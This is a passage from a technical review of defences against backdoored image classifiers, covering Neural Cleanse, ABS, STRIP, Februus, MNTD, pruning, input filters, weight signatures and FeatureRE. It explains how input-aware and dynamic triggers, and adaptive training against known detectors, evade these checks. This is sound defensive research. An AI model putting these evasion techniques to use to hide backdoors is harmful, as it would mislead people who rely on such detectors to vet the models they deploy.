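| MNTD | Anywhere | Make the model resemble known backdoored models | Nothing in particular |

STRIP and Februus examine each input as it arrives. The other five defences examine or repair a model before anyone uses it, so they offer no protection against an attacker who flips bits in a running network, whatever the trigger looks like.

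### Searching for a small pattern

Neural Cleanse takes each label in turn and uses gradient descent to find the smallest patch that gives this label to a whole set of clean images. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, write the search as choosing a mask m and a pattern t to minimise

L(M((1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ t), y_t) + r

where M is the model, x a clean image, y_t the label under test, L the cross-entropy loss, and r a term that limits the trigger's size. Without a backdoor, a patch usually has to cover much of the picture to turn every image into a "ship". With one, a patch about the size of the real trigger is enough.

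The detector then checks whether any label's patch is unusually small. Its anomaly index is the patch's distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose a model has five labels, and the patches have these sizes in pixels:

```
                          patch sizes                 median   index of the smallest
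one label backdoored      12   90   100   104   110    100      5.9
every label backdoored    11   12    13    14    15     13      1.3
```

In the first row, the distances from the median are 88, 10, 0, 4 and 10. Their median is 10, so the smallest patch has an index of 88 / 14.8 = 5.9. In the second row, all the patches are tiny, but none is unusual compared with the others, so the model passes.

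Salem and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on all three of their datasets, and it classified every backdoored model as clean. Some had a lower index than the clean model. But they had put a backdoor on every label, and the second row shows that this alone can hide small, fixed triggers. They acknowledge this as one of two likely reasons for the result. The other is that their triggers move and change. They report no test with a single target label or with a static trigger on every label, and either would have helped separate the two explanations.

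The second step of the explanation based on movement is also false for Random Backdoor. Neural Cleanse only needs to find a small patch that works on every image, not the attacker's own trigger, and Salem and colleagues train their networks to respond to many such patches. Any square of noise at any listed position should work. The search might still fail, for example by spreading a faint mask over several positions, but a lack of reusable patches would not be the reason.

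Nguyen and Tran's attack removes the reusable patch and has only one target label. Its models stayed below the detection threshold on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. In an ablation, reusable triggers made a model easy to detect, which suggests that the other models escaped detection because their triggers were not reusable.

Detectors can also miss a trigger that is small, fixed and reusable. TrojanNet, the small added network that recognises patterns in a block of four by four pixels, has such triggers, and Tang and colleagues report that the detectors they tried missed it. The added network is trained to ignore everything except its own patterns, which greatly reduces the gradients that lead to its neurons. A search by gradient descent then gets little indication of which pixels to change. TrojanNet can also cover every label at once, but this explanation applies however many labels have a trigger.

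### Raising one neuron at a time

ABS, which Liu describes in *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, looks for the backdoor inside the network. It sets a neuron's activation to different levels and measures how the outputs change. If raising one neuron is enough to make the network predict a particular label, the neuron is suspicious. A neuron can also have this effect without a backdoor, since one that responds to wings may well favour "airplane". ABS therefore optimises a trigger for the suspicious neuron and tests whether the trigger works.

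Liu also led the work on the 2018 neuron-targeting attack, and ABS follows much the same steps in reverse. It looks for a neuron already tied to a label, then computes pixels that excite it. A backdoor that runs through a single neuron, like neuron 81 in the face model, should therefore be among the easiest for ABS to find, while one that needs several neurons active together should be harder.

ABS detected no backdoors in Salem and colleagues' models. They could test it only on CIFAR-10, the one dataset the published version supported, and the models again had a backdoor on every label.

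Wang and colleagues' comparison is more informative because each model had only one target label. They trained 20 models with each kind of backdoor on CIFAR-10, along with 20 clean ones. ABS detected 18 of the BadNets models but only 3 of those with Nguyen and Tran's input-aware triggers, and it flagged no clean models. Its overall accuracy on the input-aware test was 58%, compared with the 50% that a detector would have scored by calling every model clean.

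### Blending and covering parts of an input

STRIP blends a suspicious image with several clean ones, one at a time, and gives the blends to the model. An ordinary picture of a dog mixed with a ship, a cat and a truck should get varied or uncertain answers. If a trigger survives the blending, the target label keeps winning. STRIP measures this with the entropy of the model's answers:

H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i

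where p_i is the probability of label i. If one label has a probability of 0.98 and another has 0.02, the entropy is about 0.10. If both have 0.5, it is 0.69. STRIP rejects inputs whose entropy is unusually low.

This method can detect triggers that have no fixed place or appearance, but only if they keep working when the rest of the picture changes. Nguyen and Tran's triggers stop working when another image is blended in, because blending breaks the match between the trigger and the picture. The entropies then fall in about the same range as for a clean model.

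Salem and colleagues' patches work on any picture, so variety alone should not protect them. The researchers tested only c-BaN against STRIP. For this test, they halved the strength of the patterns during training so that blending would disturb them more. On MNIST, they also moved the patches to the middle of the image, where they overlapped the digits, because blending hardly changes a patch in a black corner.

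After these changes, the entropies of triggered and clean images overlapped for some target labels, though the paper shows only the labels with the best results and doesn't report how many there were. The attack probably evaded detection more because the triggers were faint and overlapped the digits than because their patterns or positions changed. Wang and colleagues also note that STRIP fails when a trigger lies near the centre of an image or overlaps the main object, and a static trigger can do both.

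Salem and colleagues point out that with a variety of triggers, an attacker whose input is rejected can also try again with a new trigger on the same picture. But every rejected attempt gives the defender another suspicious image to study.

STRIP may not be a very demanding test. Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)*, report that it works well on the model its developers built, but much less well when the network or its training changes. Their alternative, TrojDef, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and compares how often the two most frequent labels occur. If nine of ten noisy copies are labelled "ship" and one "cat", the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which suggests a trigger. They report that, in nearly all their experiments, TrojDef accepted fewer than 0.5% of triggered inputs while wrongly rejecting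 1% of ordinary ones. TrojDef still relies on triggers that keep working when the picture changes, so input-aware triggers would probably be a problem for it too.

Februus tries to remove the trigger instead. It uses GradCAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on the model's answer. If a region's influence passes a set limit, Februus covers it with a neutral colour, and a generator fills in the gap. Salem and colleagues applied it to their CIFAR-10 models, all of which had a 100% attack success rate beforehand:

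| Backdoor | Attack success rate after Februus |
|---|---|
| Static | 0.25% |
| c-BaN | 72% |
| Random Backdoor | 80.5% |
| BaN | 81.7% |

The static result can't come from the researchers' usual test, because even a perfect repair would leave a success rate of about 10% in that test. The gap is still far too large for the difference in tests to explain.

It is less clear why Februus failed. Salem and colleagues' GradCAM images show their networks focusing on the patches, which should have made the patches easy to locate. The problem may be in a later step, such as the threshold for covering a region. The published Februus models also came with settings for other triggers, and Salem and colleagues couldn't retrain the models because the training code wasn't public.

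The location step itself is likely to fail against Nguyen and Tran's triggers. They didn't test Februus, but the highlighted areas in their GradCAM images spread across the picture. They explain that the network has to match the trigger to the picture's content, which makes both equally important. TRIM, the region-cleaning defence from September 2026, was also weaker against input-aware triggers than against fixed ones, although it reduced the success of input-aware triggers far more than Februus reduced the success of Salem and colleagues' triggers.

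### Pruning and repairing a model

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor. A defender can keep removing them until accuracy on clean images starts to fall. The method doesn't try to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

Nguyen and Tran tried removing neurons on all three datasets. However many they removed, accuracy on clean images was never much higher than the attack success rate, so they could not disable the backdoor without also making the network much less accurate. This makes sense because the network has to compare each trigger with the picture under it, and it probably uses many of the same neurons for ordinary recognition.

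A neuron targeted by a trigger should be an early candidate for pruning if ordinary pictures leave it almost inactive. In the illustration from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, the computed trigger gives the chosen neuron an activation of 10, while the plain logo gives it only 0.1. But the attack takes over an existing neuron, which the network may also need for its normal task. Tang and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that silencing the neurons behind a backdoor can greatly reduce a model's accuracy.

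Nguyen and Tran also tried Mode Connectivity, which starts from two backdoored models and looks for a path of intermediate weights from one (t = 0) to the other (t = 1). The defender trains the path on a small set of clean images and hopes that a model partway along, perhaps at t = 0.1, will be accurate but have lost the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the error rates on clean and triggered images stayed close along the whole path. The largest gap was 20 percentage points, halfway along, when the defender had 2,500 clean images. At that point the model was also making many more mistakes on clean images.

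### Training a classifier to judge models

MNTD makes no direct assumption about triggers. A defender trains many small clean and backdoored models, then trains a meta-classifier to tell them apart. The meta-classifier scores any new model, and a higher score means a backdoor is more likely.

Salem and colleagues trained 50 meta-classifiers using 200 example models. Static backdoors scored an average of 67.08, while Random Backdoor, BaN and c-BaN scored 3.05, 0.54 and 1.47. The researchers present this drop, by a factor of at least 22, as evidence that dynamic backdoors are stealthier.

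A lower score helps the attacker only if it falls below the alarm threshold. MNTD's default threshold is the median score of the models used in training. At that threshold, 98% of the meta-classifiers still flagged Random Backdoor, 74% flagged BaN and 98% flagged c-BaN. In their standard form, the dynamic attacks did not evade this detector, although the paper's abstract lists MNTD among the defences they bypass.

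When the researchers trained c-BaN against a detector of the same type, only one of the 50 meta-classifiers flagged the new model, and the attack's success rate and the model's clean accuracy each fell by less than 1%. This shows what an attacker can gain by preparing for a known detector, but not whether the trigger had to move or change, because the researchers didn't train a static backdoor the same way.

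The paper also doesn't report how many clean models the meta-classifiers flagged, so a detection rate of 98% is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues do report false alarms. In a test on WaNet, the attack that uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger, a meta-classifier caught 16 of 20 backdoored models but wrongly flagged 4 of 20 clean ones.

### Filtering every input

A user can also alter every image slightly, hoping to destroy any trigger without harming ordinary pictures. Liu and colleagues tested two such filters on their backdoored face model. One reduces the number of shades in each colour channel, for example to eight (three bits) or two (one bit). The other blurs the picture by replacing each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window. Before the blurring test, they retrained the model to make more mistakes on blurred ordinary faces, so that a defender who used the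 filter would lose more accuracy.

| Filter | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Success on known people |
|---|---|---|
| No colour filter | 71.75% | 83.65% |
| 3 bits | 69.4% | 86.4% |
| 2 bits | 57.5% | 92.55% |
| 1 bit | 30.4% | 96.65% |
| No blur (retrained model) | 68.95% | 86.2% |
| Blur, 2 × 2 window | 67.75% | 75.5% |
| Blur, 4 × 4 window | 65.95% | 66.95% |
| Blur, 8 × 8 window | 59.9% | 52.1% |

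Reducing the colours made the backdoor more reliable. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the retraining, which taught the model the trigger's pattern. Another reason may be that reducing the colours damages the face more than it damages the trigger, which makes the model less confident about people it was trained to recognise.

Blurring reduced the attack's success much more than it reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, although the researchers write that the two fall by about the same amount. With the largest window, success fell by 34 points and accuracy by 9. Even a 4 × 4 window cut success by 19 points and accuracy by 3, although the researchers had retrained the model to weaken this defence. Blurring is therefore a partial remedy for people the model was trained to recognise. It did almost nothing for other people, on whom the trigger still worked at least 98% of the time.

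Input-aware triggers held up better. On Nguyen and Tran's CIFAR-10 model, blurring with a 5 × 5 window cut accuracy on clean images to 35.24%, but the attack still succeeded 99.67% of the time. Reducing colours to three bits left clean accuracy at 85.81% and attack success at 98.76%. Reducing them to one bit lowered these to 22.87% and 89.94%.

The results for the harshest filters need caution, because a classifier that labels fewer than a quarter of ordinary images correctly might give many of them the target label even without a trigger. Neither team reports how often this happened.

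Salem and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarged them again. This reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 57.4% for Random Backdoor and 66.5% for c-BaN, but it also lowered clean accuracy by more than 15 points. Shrinking and padding had disabled an ordinary BadNets trigger with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy.

They also proposed an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Trained only on clean images, it should reproduce digits or animals well and unfamiliar patches badly. On MNIST it stopped c-BaN and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10 it reduced clean accuracy by 4.8% and the attack's success by only 25%, because detailed photographs are much harder to reconstruct than digits.

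### Traces in the weights and the errors

Liu and colleagues' attack makes the backdoor depend on a few neurons and retrains only the layers after them. These changes could reveal the backdoor even if the trigger never appears.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, look for a trace in the last layer, which holds one row of weights for each label. For a training image with activations z in the layer before, gradient descent changes the row for label i by

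ΔW_i = η · (y_i − p_i) · z

where η is the step size, p_i is the probability the network gives to label i, and y_i is 1 if i is the image's label in training and 0 otherwise. After a ReLU, the activations in z are never negative. A row's weights therefore rise only on images with its own label, and fall or stay the same on all others.

In an ordinary model, training on pictures of dogs raises weights only in the "dog" row. In a backdoored model whose target label is "ship", training on triggered pictures of dogs, cats and trucks raises weights in the "ship" row. These pictures still contain most of the features of their original classes, so the "ship" row's weights rise for the features of every class, and its average weight should end up unusually high.

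To measure this, Fields and colleagues average each row and calculate

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Suppose eight labels have averages of −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.07. Then Q is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. For eight labels, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the detector would flag the last label. The calculation needs no images and hardly any computing power.

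The researchers applied it to models that Liu and colleagues had published with their attack. The target label was a clear outlier in two speech models and in two face models, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. In the speech models, the target's average weight rose almost twice as much when the attack used a fully connected layer as when it used a convolutional one. The 2018 attack used a fully connected layer for its main face model, which seems to make the backdoor easier to detect.

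The method missed the backdoor in the age model. Retraining had raised the target row's average there too, but only slightly, and from an unusually low starting point. Comparing the altered model with the original would have revealed the change, but a user who has only the altered model can't do that.

BadNets-style backdoors raise the target row in the same way, so these results don't show that aiming at a few neurons leaves a distinct trace. On German traffic signs, the method separated 40 BadNets-style models from 20 clean ones without a mistake, with triggers of various sizes in different corners. Both kinds of attack have to connect many different pictures to a single label, and this alone could explain the trace.

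Fields and colleagues also ran a larger test on 502 clean and 174 backdoored models from TrojAI, a public collection of models with many different designs. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, the method missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Some of the other models had an Instagram filter as the trigger, which changes the whole picture in a way that depends on its content. For these, the paper gives a miss rate of 2% in its text but 16.3% in its table of error rates. The false-alarm rate is 9% in both.

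The method looks for a single outlier, so it would probably miss a model like the one in Salem and colleagues' attack, where every label is a target and every row should rise. The reasoning still partly applies to input-aware triggers with one target label, since triggered pictures of every class should raise the target row. The cross-trigger examples would work against this, because they pair similar patterns with correct labels. Fields and colleagues tested neither attack.

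An attacker can hide the trace by penalising the target row's average during training. In the researchers' traffic-sign test, this lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack's success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also made many of the target row's weights cluster at the same small negative value. This new trace was obvious in a plot, but the original calculation would not detect it.

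*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* also suggests detecting backdoors by looking at a model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that the clean face model's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the labels, while the target label was the most common wrong answer from the backdoored model. They report similar patterns for their other models.

The paper doesn't say whether the wrong answers came only from ordinary photographs. If some of the photographs contained the trigger, the result is expected, and a defender without a triggered image couldn't repeat the test. But the check could also work on ordinary photographs, because retraining strengthens the path to the target label, which may be enough to make the model assign some borderline faces to it. With 2,622 labels, 1,000 mistakes would average fewer than one per label, so even 20 for the same person would be conspicuous. The check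 would not work if every label had a backdoor, because no single label would stand out.

Another way to find backdoor neurons, proposed by Tang and colleagues, is to generate the pattern that most excites each hidden neuron. A neuron that responds to a tiny trigger should have an unusually small pattern. This method seems better suited to neurons that an attacker added to recognise a trigger than to the neuron chosen in the face model. That neuron existed before the attack and may respond most strongly to something much larger than the trigger.

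### Searching activations instead of pixels

FeatureRE, Wang and colleagues' own detector, searches the network's activations for a pattern that triggered images share. An input-aware trigger has different pixels for every image, but all the triggers have to lead to the same label. The researchers therefore expected certain neurons to take almost the same values whenever the backdoor is active, whatever else is in the picture. They plotted activations from the last convolutional layer of models with six different backdoors and found that most triggered images had similar values for the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor.

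The detector splits the network at that layer. The first part, A, turns an image into activations a, and the second part, B, turns the activations into an answer. For a suspected target label, the search looks for a mask m over the neurons and a set of values t that make B give this label when the activations become

(1 − m) ∘ a + m ∘ t

If an image's activations are 2, 5 and 1, and the mask selects only the third neuron, whose replacement value is 9, then B receives 2, 5 and 9. The same replacement has to work on many clean images.

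On its own, this search could produce activations that no image would cause, so the detector trains a small generator, F, at the same time. F alters each clean image, and t is the average of the selected activations over the altered images. F may change each image only slightly, the selected activations must be similar across the altered images, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the activations. If the replacement gives more than 80% of images the suspected label, the detector reports a backdoor.

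F can make a different change to every image, so the detector doesn't need a reusable pixel pattern. The table compares this detector with DeepInspect and K-Arm, which both look for such a pattern. For each backdoor, it shows how many of the 20 CIFAR-10 models with that backdoor each detector caught.

| Detector | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
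| DeepInspect | 20 | 11 | 4 | 2 of 20 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 9 | 2 | 0 of 20 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 19 | 1 of 20 |

A search through pixels missed the backdoor because its trigger wasn't reusable, but a search through activations still found it. WaNet's results show that the two older detectors also perform poorly on a reusable trigger that isn't a patch.

FeatureRE also caught 9 of 10 backdoored models in which the trigger shifted each class to the next, with one false alarm among 10 clean models, so it doesn't depend on the backdoor having a single target label. With ISSBA, which hides a message in faint noise, it caught 4 of 5 backdoored models and flagged none of 5 clean ones. Wang and colleagues mention Salem and colleagues' attacks as examples of triggers that older detectors can't reconstruct, but they tested neither those attacks nor the 2018 neuron-targeting attack.

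Once FeatureRE has found the neurons, it can disable the backdoor by reversing the sign of their activations. For input-aware triggers, this cut the attack success rate from 92.44% to 0.38%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.62% to 91.43%. The better of two other repair methods left the success rate at 10.33% and reduced clean accuracy to 86.88%.

FeatureRE needs about ten clean images of each class, and detection became much less accurate with fewer. An attacker can also train a model to be harder for FeatureRE to detect. When Wang and colleagues trained BadNets models with an extra penalty that mixed the backdoor's activations with those of ordinary features, FeatureRE's detection accuracy dropped from 98% to 65%. The penalty also lowered the models' clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack's success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%. A buyer who knows what clean accuracy to expect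 might notice a loss of seven points.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than these tests suggest, because half of the tested models had backdoors. Suppose a company checks 1,000 downloaded models, of which 10 have an input-aware backdoor, and FeatureRE performs as it did on CIFAR-10. It would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real. This estimate is rough because it relies on one false alarm in 20 clean models, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.
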